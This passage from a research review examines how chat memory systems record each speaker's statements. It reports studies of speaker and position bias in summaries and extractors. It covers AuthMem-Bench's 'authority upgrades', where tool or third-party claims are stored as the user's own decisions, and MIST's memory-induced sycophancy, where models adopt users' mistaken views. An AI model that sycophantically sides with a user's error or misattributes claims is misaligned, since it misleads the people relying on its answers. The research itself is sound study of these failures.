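Another DyadMem experiment bears only indirectly on two-sided memory. Tao and colleagues had each model build two stores from the same 500 histories, reading both speakers' turns for both. One store held only working methods that an assistant could reuse with anyone, while the other held information about the user and methods suited to that user. They then asked 1,735 questions about how the assistant should work with that particular user.

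The second store led to better answers for 17 of the 20 models. The average gain was 3.2 percentage points for open-weight models and 3.7 for proprietary ones. Individual results ranged from a gain of 9.8 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a loss of 3.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Some gain was to be expected, since the instructions for the first store excluded anything specific to the user.

The experiment shows that an assistant's memory of its own methods benefits from information about the user, but not how much a user-only store would gain from the assistant's statements, which is what the two camps disagree about. Measuring that gain would require building one store from the user's turns and another from both speakers' turns, then asking the same questions of each.

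### Recording who said what

The simplest way to credit a statement is to name the speaker in the sentence, as in "Assistant recommended the hotel by the park". This works in any system that stores text, but a later rewrite can drop "Assistant recommended". Storing the speaker in a separate field is more reliable. If an item comes from a single turn, the program can copy the role from the transcript without calling a model. An item merged from several turns may have no single speaker, so it is better to store a claim and the reply to it as two linked items.

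Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, propose a fuller record. They surveyed 71 works on tracing how agents reach their results, and argue that whenever a system writes a memory, it should also save where the content came from and what happened to it on the way. In the penicillin dialogue, the assistant said that many childhood rashes are not allergies. Their fields could be filled in for that statement as follows:

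| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Source type | Assistant's reply |
| Timestamp | Date and time of the reply |
| Authoring agent | The model that wrote the memory |
| Supporting evidence | Link to the reply in the transcript |
| Transformation | Paraphrase of one turn |
| Confidence | High |
| Update history | No changes |

The confidence field needs a definition. It could mean confidence that the assistant made the statement or confidence that the statement is true, and these can differ widely. A chat memory would also need to add the assistant's ordinary replies to the survey's examples of sources, which include user input, retrieved documents and tool outputs.

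Wang and colleagues found that existing memory systems all at least partly support tracing how items are written and retrieved, but none fully supports handling conflicts between items or checking an item against its evidence. A system needs those last two functions to keep a user's claim together with the assistant's correction. The researchers rated the systems themselves, without an independent second rater.

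Jiang and colleagues already link each memory of an event to the turns it came from. They use these links in training, rewarding a model if the retrieved memories come from turns that annotators marked as evidence. They also label each memory for tense, subjectivity and certainty. The certainty label could preserve the "I think" that extraction tends to drop, but they use it to match memories to questions. None of the three labels identifies the speaker.

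Wu and colleagues avoid the need for labels by storing each user message and the assistant's reply together, unaltered. Their search index contains only the user's messages and extracted facts about the user, but the reader model receives both speakers' original words. Adding the extracted facts to the index improved answer accuracy by 5.4% on average.

### Cost

Assistant replies are long, and in JustMem's results, adding whole conversations helped only with questions about what the assistant had said. This gives critics a good reason to leave the replies out.

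Supporters can argue that a system can record an assistant's reply without storing all of it. "Assistant recommended the hotel by the park" takes one line, however long the original answer was. DyadMem's instructions also exclude general knowledge from the lasting types, and anything a model could easily look up again. The JustMem experiment did not test short, credited notes, so it doesn't show whether they would help or hurt.

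Even short notes can add up to a large store. The median reference store in DyadMem has about 324 items, or roughly 20 per session, while JustMem writes about eight cards per session. The comparison is rough because the conversations differ. Most of the extra work would be in writing and searching the store, because the reader model receives only the items that the search selects.

### Privacy

A store that keeps both sides can contain the model's remarks about the user as well as the user's own disclosures. Links to source turns are useful only while the company keeps the transcripts. Wu and colleagues warn that stored conversations can leak personal information, and that a system could be less trustworthy if it has no way to delete memories.

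The links can also make deletion more thorough. Wang and colleagues point out that a system can find everything derived from a private item if it records what each memory came from and what it influenced. When a user deletes a conversation about their health, the system could also remove the facts and summaries based on it. Without those records, a summary that mentions the illness might survive. A company could also delete transcripts after a set period and keep the source labels, but nobody could then check whether the labels were right.

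### The assistant's mistakes

Critics also worry that storing both sides will preserve the assistant's errors and guesses. For example, when a user asks for a recipe without cheese, the assistant might begin its reply with "Since you're lactose intolerant." Under DyadMem's rules, that guess cannot become a stored fact about the user, because assistant turns may not produce user_profile or fact entries. A separate rule excludes the assistant's speculation from every type of entry. An answer to a one-time question, such as the price of a flight, can be stored only as an event in the conversation.

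A memory that credits a statement to its speaker is also accurate as long as the speaker said it, even if the statement is false. If the deadline is June 15, the memory "The deadline is June 30" is wrong, but "Assistant said the deadline is June 30" is still true if the assistant said so. In the earlier formula for deciding what to store, *p* was the probability that an item is true. For a credited statement, *p* is the probability that the speaker said it, which is close to 1 if the program copied the role and the paraphrase is faithful.

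The formula covers only the harm from false items, but a true report of a false statement can still mislead. A reader model that ignores "Assistant said" will treat the wrong deadline as correct, so the defense works only if models use source labels. Researchers have tested separately whether models do this.

Models also often delete the wrong memories when they update the store. In one DyadMem test, models received the reference memories and decided what to add and what to delete. On average, 84% of the deletions by open-weight models and 78% of those by proprietary models were wrong. When the assistant corrects a user's claim, it is therefore safer to keep both statements and record which came later and how the user responded.

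Source labels can be wrong. If a writer model credits its own guess to the user, the label makes the false memory more convincing, because the guess appears to come from the person who would know.

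## Do summaries and memory extractors favour one speaker?

Arguments about whose words to store assume that a writer model may treat two speakers differently. This is hard to check in ordinary chats, because the user and the assistant rarely say the same things. If a memory store mentions the user's childhood rash but not the assistant's explanation of allergies, the writer model may have favoured the user, or it may have favoured personal facts over medical ones. Some researchers have studied conversations between people, where the speakers' roles are more alike. Others have moved one claim from one source to another within a conversation and checked in which cases a model saves it.

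### Speaking order in the European Parliament

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) used 1,242 speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006. Five models summarized every debate in English: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two smaller open-weight models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

Standard scores compare a whole summary with its whole source, so they can miss when a summary swaps two speakers' opinions. The researchers illustrate this with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste and Ringo prefers pastries. On BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare the meanings of two texts, a faithful summary scored 0.79. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72, well above an accurate paraphrase at 0.62.

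To catch such errors, they used another model, Qwen3, to extract what each summary attributed to each speaker, then compared each extraction with that person's original speech. The swapped summary's score fell to 0.50, below the paraphrase's 0.56. Three experts checked 30 of Qwen3's extractions and judged 96% of them accurate.

A regression then related each speaker's score to the time of the speech. Let *x* run from 0 for the start of the debate to 1 for the last speech, and let *μ* be the expected score. For a summary written in one step from the full debate, the equation is

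logit(*μ*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x* + *β*₂*x*²

where logit(*μ*) = ln(*μ*/(1 − *μ*)), which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 1. A negative *β*₁ with a positive *β*₂ produces a U-shaped curve, on which scores fall after the opening speeches and recover toward the end. Other ways of summarizing get extra terms that shift all three coefficients, so each method has its own curve.

For Claude Sonnet 4 the coefficients are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. At the midpoint of a debate the right-hand side is −0.174 − 2.205 + 0.828 = −1.55, which corresponds to a score of 0.17. At the start it is −0.174, or a score of 0.46. The same calculation for all five models gives these scores:

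| Model | One step: start | Middle | End | Two-level: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored late ones and ignored many people in the middle. Cunningham and colleagues describe GPT-5 as the exception to speaking-order bias. Its representation of later speakers declined far less than the Claude models' did, but the downward slope in its regression is also statistically significant.

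Early speeches in a parliamentary debate may contain more that belongs in a summary, and the regression doesn't control for a speech's length or importance. But that can't be the whole explanation, because all five models summarized the same debates, and some favored the beginning while others favored the end.

The "two-level" columns refer to a hierarchical method in which a model first summarizes each speech separately under fixed headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and the proposals. It then summarizes all the positions together, all the arguments together and so on, and finally combines these summaries into one text. This flattened the curve for every model. In the three larger models, this was partly because the opening speakers' scores fell.

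A simpler version skips the middle stage and combines the speech summaries directly. With Phi-4, this worsened the order bias, raising the implied score for the last speaker from 0.19 to 0.55 and leaving the midpoint at 0.08. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the bias.

With speaking order held constant, the Claude summaries also covered left-of-center parties more completely than others, mostly because they left out less of what those parties' members said. Older and much smaller models showed a similar leaning when summarizing opinions from social media. Speakers of less widely used languages scored lower too, even when the models worked from official English translations, though some of that loss may come from the translations or the embeddings. Speaking order had a larger effect than any difference between languages.

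### Position in everyday conversations

In *PoSum-Bench*, Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025) looked for position bias in more ordinary material. They had ten small open-weight models summarize 2,773 conversations, ranging from brief everyday dialogues and customer-service calls to long meetings. They used embeddings to find the sentences each summary represented least, then checked whether those sentences were nearer the beginning or the end of the conversation.

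In short English conversations, every model favored the beginning more often than the end (37 to 47% of summaries versus 23 to 32%, depending on the model). In French customer-service calls, nine of the ten models favored the end slightly more often.

The measure is rough. When Sun and colleagues tested it on artificial summaries copied entirely from the first 15% of each short English conversation, it classified only 69% of them as favoring the beginning. They also found almost no bias in long conversations, but they warn that the models may have covered too little of a long meeting for any preference to show.

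In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan et al., 2026), annotators checked Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. They found that 29.7% of the summaries entirely omitted at least one turn other than a greeting. Most of the omitted turns came from the middle of the conversation.

The annotators also found that 20.8% of the summaries presented a speaker's claim as fact. Often the claim was a person's explanation, at the start of the conversation, of why they wanted help. Ramnath and colleagues consider this harmless in casual use but a problem in a setting such as banking. These percentages, like DyadMem's capture scores, combine both speakers, so they don't show whose turns the summaries missed.

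Position bias probably affects a chat differently from a parliamentary debate. A member of parliament may speak once, so a model that neglects that part of the debate loses everything the person said. A user and an assistant take turns throughout, so a model that neglects the middle loses some of what each said. Position clearly separates them only at the two ends, since the user normally sends the first message and the assistant the last. Because a correction comes after the claim it corrects, a model that favors the beginning of a conversation may also keep a mistaken opening statement and lose the correction, without preferring either speaker.

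### Customers and agents in call-center summaries

Calls to a company are more like an assistant chat, because one side asks for help and the other gives it. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Spot the BlindSpots*, had 20 models summarize 2,500 real calls. They note that most earlier work on bias in summaries concerned social groups or position in the text. Their framework, BlindSpot, compares each transcript with its summary on 15 dimensions, including the speaker.

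BlindSpot divides the summary into propositions, each usually a single claim, and traces them back to the turns they came from. For each speaker *c*, let *P*(*c*) be the share of turns in the call and *Q*(*c*) the share of propositions in the summary. The framework measures the difference as total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |*P*(*c*) − *Q*(*c*)|

If the customer and the agent each take half the turns, but 65% of the summary's propositions come from the agent, the distance is ½(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. With two speakers, this distance equals the share of the summary that has shifted from one to the other.

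Jensen–Shannon divergence is another common way to compare two distributions. It measures how far each one is from their average, *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*):

JSD = ½ Σ *P*(*c*) log₂(*P*(*c*)/*M*(*c*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*c*) log₂(*Q*(*c*)/*M*(*c*))

In the example, *M* is 57.5% agent and 42.5% customer, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.017. Both measures run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, but the Jensen–Shannon value for this shift is about nine times smaller than the other. A low Jensen–Shannon value can therefore accompany a noticeable change in how much space each speaker gets.

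The average total variation distance for speaker was 0.148, almost exactly the shift in the example. Individual models ranged from 0.134 to 0.171. Only turn length and urgency had lower averages, while the order of events reached 0.729.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of labels in the transcript that appear anywhere in the summary. Coverage was highest for the speaker dimension, at 98.05%. With two speakers, coverage is 100% if both appear in the summary and 50% if only one does, so this average means about 4% of summaries left one speaker out completely.

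BlindSpot concludes that models preserve speakers well, but its measure is too coarse to show much more than that both parties usually appear. Total variation distance ignores direction, so the average could be the same whether summaries consistently favored agents or favored agents in half the calls and customers in the rest. Counting turns also gives "okay" the same weight as a long account of a billing problem. Comparisons between dimensions favor the speaker dimension, because covering two labels is much easier than covering the 22 that BlindSpot uses for topics.

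A summary can mention both people and still omit much of what one of them did. Summaries covered only 67% of the agent's types of action, such as asking for information or confirming that the customer had understood. Across all the models, summaries gave too little space to rapport and to directives, which are concrete steps that someone is told to take. Those steps may be the most useful thing the agent said if the customer calls back a week later.

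The researchers then wrote a prompt describing the omissions they had found. Coverage averaged over all dimensions rose in all nine models, by a mean of 3.6 points, though most of the summaries also became longer. This prompt worked better than the general request for equal attention in the parliamentary study, perhaps because it listed what the models had been leaving out.

### The same claim from a different source

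None of these studies holds the content fixed, but Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) do so for memory extraction in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, using a benchmark called AuthMem-Bench. They took 50 customer-service conversations between a user and a tool-using AI agent and inserted a four-message exchange into each: a user request, a tool call, the tool's result and the assistant's reply.

Each exchange comes in two versions that differ only in where one claim appears. In one pair, the user asks about an airline's cancellation policy. In the first version, the user adds that their home city is Asterhaven. In the second, that claim appears only in the tool's result, attributed to a third-party report. Applying seven claim templates to 50 conversations gives 350 pairs.

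The design avoids several problems in the earlier studies. The claim has the same content in both versions and moves by at most three messages in a much longer conversation, so length and position can explain very little of any difference.

Seven models extracted up to 16 memories from each conversation, using seven sets of instructions. Five sets adapt the prompts of real memory systems (an older and a newer one from Mem0, and one each from LangMem, Graphiti and Letta) to a common format, so the experiment compares instructions rather than complete products. The researchers wrote the other two sets, one modeled on Mem0 and a neutral one that asks only for lasting information likely to be useful later.

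A separate model judged whether each store contained the claim. If the claim came from a source other than the user, the judge also decided whether the memory kept that limitation or presented the claim as an unqualified fact, decision or rule. Zhan and colleagues call the loss of this limitation an authority upgrade, because a later model could take the memory as permission to act. Two other models reviewed a sample that included the most doubtful cases, and a majority vote would have changed only 0.57% of all judgments.

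On average, models saved the claim in 61.5% of cases when the user stated it and in 26.0% when another source did. The rate was higher for the user in all 49 combinations of model and instructions. When another source stated the claim, models upgraded it in 17.8% of cases and saved it with the source's limits intact in 8.2%, so about two thirds of these saved claims no longer showed that the user hadn't made them.

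Pooling the seven models gives these results for each set of instructions:

| Instructions | Saved when the user said it | Saved when another source did | Of all cases, with source kept | Of all cases, upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, older | 59.6% | 8.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Modeled on Mem0 | 56.3% | 17.1% | 0.7% | 16.4% |
| Neutral | 58.0% | 25.3% | 3.7% | 21.6% |
| Letta | 59.6% | 30.2% | 8.2% | 22.0% |
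| Graphiti | 62.6% | 33.2% | 9.3% | 24.0% |
| LangMem | 62.4% | 33.9% | 17.9% | 16.0% |
| Mem0, newer | 72.0% | 34.2% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The gap is still 33 points under the neutral instructions, which don't tell the model to prefer the user. The preference must therefore come largely from how the models select what to remember, or from how the claims were presented.

Instructions can widen or narrow the gap. Mem0's newer prompt reflects its change of policy toward storing the assistant's statements, and claims from other sources survived about four times as often under it as under the older prompt. The upgrade rate also rose, from 7.6% to 17.1%, but half of the surviving claims kept their source, up from one in twenty. The newer prompt and LangMem's both contain explicit advice about attributing or qualifying statements, and they preserved sources far more often than the other prompts.

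A low upgrade rate doesn't by itself show that a system handles sources carefully. GPT-5.5 with Mem0's older prompt was the only combination with no upgrades, and that was because it saved none of the 350 claims from other sources.

### Making models keep the claim

To separate whether a model saves a claim from how it writes the claim down, the researchers marked the claim with tags and extended the neutral instructions with an order to store it.

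| Instructions | Saved when the user said it | Saved when another source did | Upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 58.0% | 25.3% | 21.6% |
| Claim marked for storage | 98.2% | 83.5% | 55.8% |
| Marked, and told to keep the source | 98.6% | 82.5% | 9.9% |

Telling the models to save more of what other sources said, without telling them how to attribute it, mainly increased misattribution. This matters for proposals for two-sided memory, because a developer who only tells an extractor to stop ignoring the assistant may get a store with more of the assistant's content, much of it written as if it came from the user.

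The additional instruction to preserve sources reduced upgrades by 46 points and left retention almost unchanged. The models were told to distinguish what the user stated or decided, what an assistant suggested, what a tool or third party reported, and what remained uncertain.

Zhan and colleagues' figures suggest that the instructions matter at least as much as the underlying model, where they argue the main weakness still lies. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average upgrade rate across the seven original sets, at 30.4%, but its rate was only 0.6% when it was told to keep the source. It evidently could record sources but hadn't done so unprompted. GPT-5.4 mini fits Zhan and colleagues' view better, since it still upgraded 29.7% of cases under the same instruction. Real conversations will also be harder, because nobody marks the important claim in advance.

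### A suggestion from the assistant

The overall gap of 61.5% to 26.0% is not a comparison of users with assistants. Only one of the seven templates puts the claim in an assistant's message, and the others rely on outside material such as tool results. The templates also produced very different results:

| What the source other than the user supplied | Saved when the user said it | Saved when the other source did | Upgraded |
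|---|---|---|---|
| A third party's report of a fact about the user | 83.9% | 54.6% | 39.1% |
| A procedure from outside | 80.9% | 40.0% | 34.2% |
| An unendorsed claim relevant to the task | 33.8% | 21.3% | 16.6% |
| A claim with mixed user and tool evidence | 33.2% | 19.3% | 16.0% |
| An option that a tool reported or recommended | 18.0% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| A preference suggested from outside | 85.7% | 15.8% | 3.3% |
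| A standing choice suggested by the assistant | 95.1% | 27.4% | 13.0% |

In the last row, the assistant proposes a lasting setting that is up to the user. Models saved the proposal in 27.4% of cases, but saved the same choice in 95.1% of cases when the user stated it. This 68-point gap is nearly twice the overall average. Models recorded slightly less than half of the saved proposals as the user's own decision.

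The gap may not reflect a preference for users, because the two versions differ in more than the speaker. The user's statement is a decision, while the assistant's is only a proposal, which the user neither accepts nor repeats. A model that saved decisions and dropped unaccepted proposals, whoever made them, would produce much the same gap.

The benchmark's result for suggestions combines the effect of who spoke with the effect of whether the user endorsed the option. Two versions of the conversation that the benchmark lacks would help separate these effects. The user would accept the assistant's proposal in one and mention the option without choosing it in the other. If models saved accepted proposals about as often as the user's own decisions, endorsement would explain most of the gap. If they still dropped accepted proposals, the role label would be the more likely cause.

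Save rates also differ greatly between rows with the same speaker. Models saved 95.1% of the user's standing choices but only 18.0% of the options the user explicitly picked for the task at hand, probably because they treated a single booking as temporary. The kind of statement can therefore matter more than who made it, since an assistant's unaccepted proposal for a lasting setting was saved more often than a user's actual choice for one occasion.

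### When unequal retention is reasonable

An extractor can retain a larger share of one speaker's claims even if it doesn't use speaker identity. Suppose 80% of the user's claims are personal and 20% are general, while 20% of the assistant's are personal and 80% are general. Suppose also that the extractor keeps 60% of personal claims and 10% of general ones, whoever makes them. The user's retention rate is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50%, and the assistant's is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%.

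More generally, let *w* be the share of a speaker's claims that belong to kind *k*, and let *r* be the rate at which the extractor keeps claims of that kind. With *U* for the user and *A* for the assistant, the difference between their retention rates splits into two parts:

*r*(*U*) − *r*(*A*) = Σ *w*(*U*,*k*)[*r*(*U*,*k*) − *r*(*A*,*k*)] + Σ [*w*(*U*,*k*) − *w*(*A*,*k*)]*r*(*A*,*k*)

The first sum is the part of the gap that comes from treating the same kind of claim differently depending on who said it. The second is the part that comes from the speakers saying different kinds of things. In the example, the first sum is zero and the second accounts for all 30 points. A developer may want such a gap in a store about the user. AuthMem-Bench comes closest to measuring the first sum, but it covers only claims about the user or a task being done for them, and it doesn't separate the effect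 of the speaker from the effect of endorsement.

Differences in message length can also create a gap without any preference for one speaker. If a user's message makes two claims and the assistant's reply makes ten, a summary with two claims from each keeps all of the user's and a fifth of the assistant's. Each speaker took half the turns and gets half the summary, so BlindSpot's measure would show no distortion. Retention rates are more useful for checking whether an explanation survived, while the share of space is more relevant to whether one speaker dominates the summary.

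Dropping a proposal that the user ignored may be a fault, depending on what questions the store will be used to answer. Recording it as the user's decision is always wrong, so the 13.0% in the table is a clearer failure than the much larger number of omissions.

The user's agreement also matters more for some claims than for others. If an assistant proposes paper receipts, it makes sense for an extractor to wait until the user accepts before recording "The user wants paper receipts". But a correction such as "Many childhood rashes are not allergies" is equally true whether the user accepts it or answers "perhaps". An extractor that required agreement for both kinds of claim would handle the receipts correctly but could discard the correction because the user wasn't persuaded. The 27.4% can't be used to estimate how often corrections survive, because none of the seven templates has an assistant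 correct a user's factual mistake.

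## How dropping the assistant's corrections changes later answers

In most dialogues of another benchmark, MIST (Memory Influence on Sycophancy Tests), a simulated user insists on a mistaken view and the assistant corrects it. A model later answers a neutral question on the same subject. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) used MIST in *Recalling Too Well* to compare models that could read the whole conversation with models that had only a memory system's notes.

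Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Usually the user has just stated the view that the model agrees with. In memory-induced sycophancy, the view comes from an earlier conversation through the memory store, and the new question may not mention it.

### How the dialogues were built

Bensal and colleagues began with 598 multiple-choice questions from existing tests: 198 on graduate-level science, 200 on medicine and 200 on everyday moral dilemmas. They report the science and medical questions together as MIST-Science and the dilemmas as MIST-Moral.

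For each science or medical question, a model received the correct answer, picked a plausible wrong one and wrote a misconception that would lead to it. For example, one question was what adenine normally pairs with in DNA. The answer is thymine. The model picked uracil as the wrong answer and wrote the misconception that adenine pairs with uracil in nucleic acids generally, when it does so only in RNA. For each dilemma, the model wrote a belief that might lead someone to choose the action the source dataset labels immoral.

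Two models then acted out a conversation of up to four messages each. One played a user instructed to assert the misconception and persist if challenged, and the other played an assistant that corrects the user kindly without endorsing the mistake. In the DNA dialogue, the user says it is fascinating that adenine pairs with uracil in both RNA and DNA. The assistant replies that adenine pairs with thymine in DNA, but the user keeps returning to RNA and never plainly concedes.

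Paid annotators read 50 conversations of each type, along with 50 real chats. A majority of annotators rated the conversation at least partly realistic in 90% of the science conversations, 76% of the moral ones and 94% of the real chats. At least one annotator rated it "very realistic" in 38% of the science conversations, 82% of the moral ones and 96% of the real chats.

### Five conditions and a formula

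Each model answered every question under five conditions. In the zero-shot condition, it received only the question. In the chat-history condition, it received the whole dialogue as ordinary user and assistant messages, followed by the question. In the other three, a commercial memory system (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) processed the dialogue, and the model received the resulting items as a bulleted list headed "Available memories", followed by the question.

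For a given question, let *c* be the correct answer, *b* the wrong answer that the misconception supports, *z* the model's zero-shot answer and *y* its answer in the condition being tested. The sycophancy rate is

P(*y* = *b* | *z* = *c*)

This rate is the number of questions on which the model switched from the correct answer to the user's, divided by the number it first answered correctly. It excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway and switches to some other wrong answer. Bensal and colleagues also report a broader "abandonment" rate, which includes every switch away from the correct answer.

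### The moral questions

Without any context, GPT-5.2 answered about 190 of the 200 moral questions correctly (94.8%). Each count below is a sycophancy rate multiplied by those 190 correct answers. All percentages are averages over five runs.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Sycophancy rate | Answers switched, of about 190 | Accuracy on all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone, asked again | 1.0% | 2 | 94.8% |
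| Full chat history | 5.7% | 11 | 89.7% |
| Zep's memories | 18.1% | 34 | 78.6% |
| MemOS's memories | 34.3% | 65 | 62.3% |
| Mem0's memories | 41.2% | 78 | 55.7% |

With Mem0, the model switched to the user's answer about seven times as often as after reading the full conversation. Its accuracy with Mem0 was 55.7%, only slightly better than guessing between the two options in each question.

Very little remembered text was enough to change later answers. Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 memories per question, totaling 47 tokens. In one dialogue, a mother defends putting off a diaper change. The assistant evidently brings up the baby's skin health, because she concedes that point before repeating her view. Mem0's only memory describes a busy mom who thinks a delay is fine if the baby isn't crying or upset. With that memory in its input, the model changed its answer to a question about whether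 another mother should deal with a diaper right away.

The diaper memory correctly attributes the view to the user but omits the assistant's objection. The model followed the view even though the memory presented it as the user's.

### Science, medicine and mathematics

Memory had a much smaller effect on questions with an objective answer. GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate on MIST-Science was 1.1% with the full chat history, 2.6% with MemOS, 3.5% with Mem0 and 3.7% with Zep. Out of the roughly 340 questions that count toward the rate, the model switched about 4 answers with the full chat history and 9 to 12 with a memory system. The increases for Mem0 and Zep are statistically significant on both tests that Bensal and colleagues ran, while the increase for MemOS is significant on only one.

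On university-level mathematics problems, they found no effect. GPT-5.2's rate was between 0.2% and 0.5% in every condition. They suggest that a model is most easily swayed when questions are ambiguous and it is less confident. This fits the pattern across the three subjects, although they did not measure confidence.

### Five models

Bensal and colleagues also tested four other models. They averaged three runs per model, so the figures for GPT-5.2 differ slightly from those above. The table shows sycophancy rates on the moral questions.

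| Model | Full chat history | Zep | MemOS | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 15.9% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 17.1% | 34.6% | 41.0% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 17.3% | 30.6% | 46.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 21.0% | 47.9% | 55.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 31.8% | 61.1% | 69.8% |

The memory systems rank in the same order for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the user's view best when it had the whole conversation, but with Mem0 it did no better than GPT-5.2. A model's behavior in an ordinary chat is therefore a poor predictor of its behavior with memory.

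On the science questions, Qwen 3.5's sycophancy rate rose the most, from 3.5% with the chat history to 14.4% with Mem0. MiniMax 2.5's rate was slightly lower with MemOS (4.9%) than with the chat history (5.7%), a difference small enough to be chance. This is the one exception in the results of *Recalling Too Well* to its claim that memory increases sycophancy in all conditions.

### When the assistant agrees, objects or persuades

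If Mem0's memories leave out what the assistant said, it should make little difference whether the assistant agreed with the user or objected. Bensal and colleagues tested this by generating new versions of the dialogues. In one, the assistant supports the user's mistaken view. In another, it firmly contradicts the user. In a third, it contradicts the user and the user gives way. These are GPT-5.2's sycophancy rates on the moral questions:

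| What happened in the dialogue | Full chat history | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant agreed with the user | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Assistant corrected the user kindly | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Assistant firmly objected | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Assistant objected and the user gave way | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

When the later model saw the full chat, the rate was two thirds lower if the assistant had firmly objected four times than if it had agreed four times. With Mem0, the rate barely changed, falling from 43.7% to 42.1%. It fell proportionally more on science, from 4.1% to 2.7%.

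Zep's rate dropped from 24.8% to 15.7% on the moral questions and from 8.5% to 3.6% on science. Zep stores a graph of short statements, and some of them record the assistant's side, such as "Assistant suggests saying a brief goodbye to the host". Others repeat the user's claims without attributing them to the user. For example, the model received "friends often enjoy being generous toward the user when they are drunk" before a question about a drunk friend and a taxi fare, and it switched to the user's answer.

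A user's retraction lowered Mem0's rate to 6.9%, a much larger effect than an assistant's objection had. An extractor that attends mainly to the user will record a correction if the user repeats it. The simulated users did this thoroughly because they were instructed to admit the mistake and restate the correct view. Real people often just stop arguing. If they only say "Perhaps", as in the penicillin dialogue, such an extractor would have almost nothing to store.

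Lost corrections can explain only part of the gap between Mem0 and the full chat. In the first row of the table, the assistant agreed with the user, so there was no correction to lose, but the rate was still 28 points higher with Mem0 than with the full chat. When the assistant firmly objected, the gap was 37 points. Having a correction to drop therefore added only about 9 points, and most of the gap must have another source.

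### Accurate memories helped too

In another set of dialogues, the user held the correct view and the assistant agreed. Bensal and colleagues measured how often a model that had first answered wrongly switched to the correct answer. On the moral dilemmas, the rate was 86.7% with Mem0 and 72.3% with the full chat. GPT-5.2 got only about 10 of the 200 dilemmas wrong at first, so the difference is one or two dilemmas.

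The science results come from nearly 50 initially wrong answers. Mem0 corrected 37.8% of them and the full chat corrected 40.1%, so a short note was about as good as the whole conversation at passing on a correct belief. People who favor storing the user's words would hope for this result, but it also means the model moved toward the stored view whether that view was right or wrong.

### Separating the content from the way it is presented

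A memory system changes two things at once. It replaces the transcript with selected statements, and it presents them under the heading "Available memories" instead of as messages in a conversation. Bensal and colleagues separated these by combining each type of content with different prompts, including a minimal one. The full chat history in its usual format, taken from the main results for GPT-5.2, completes the table of sycophancy rates on the moral questions:

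| Content | Chat-history prompt | Minimal prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | about 6% | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 20.0% | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Replacing the transcript with extracted memories raised the rate by 10 to 15 points, depending on the prompt. Switching from the chat-history prompt to the memory prompt raised the rate by 15 points for the transcript and 11 for the memories. Even with the full transcript, including the assistant's objections, GPT-5.2 sided with the user more than three times as often when the prompt presented the conversation as memory.

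On the science questions, the rates under the memory prompt were 3.9% for memories and 2.4% for the transcript. Under the minimal prompt, they were 3.6% and 1.5%. The direction is the same, but each difference involves only a few questions.

Bensal and colleagues identify extraction as the main cause of the harm. Their figures support it as one cause, but on the moral questions the way memories were presented mattered about as much. Presentation also helps explain why Mem0 did so much harm in the dialogues without any correction. A model may treat a line under "Available memories" as something to act on, but a user's remark in a conversation as one side of a discussion. This is a guess, because the experiment compares whole prompts and does not show how the model interpreted them.

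### Selection matters more than length

Mem0's memories are also far shorter than the dialogues, and brevity alone might raise the sycophancy rate. To test this, Bensal and colleagues replaced the memories with summaries of different target lengths, from very short to almost as long as the original dialogue. The sycophancy rate showed no consistent trend with length. At every length it was lower than with extracted memories, averaging 57% of that rate on the moral questions and 45% on the science questions.

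A short text can therefore preserve what the later model needs, and whether it does depends more on what the writer selects than on how much it cuts. But the summaries also differ from Mem0's memories in that they cover both speakers and are continuous prose, in which a reply follows the claim it answers.

One question was about which lifestyle factors do not confound comparisons between the health of vegetarians and meat-eaters. In the dialogue, the user claims that smoking habits are similar in both groups, and the assistant says they often differ. Mem0 kept only the user's position, and the model switched to the user's answer. Zep kept six fragments, including statements that smoking habits "can vary significantly" and "are generally similar", and the assistant's advice to account for differences. The model again switched to the user's answer. It kept the correct answer with a summary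 that set out the user's argument, the assistant's reply and the user's response to that reply. This single example suggests that saving both claims may not be enough if the summary doesn't connect them.

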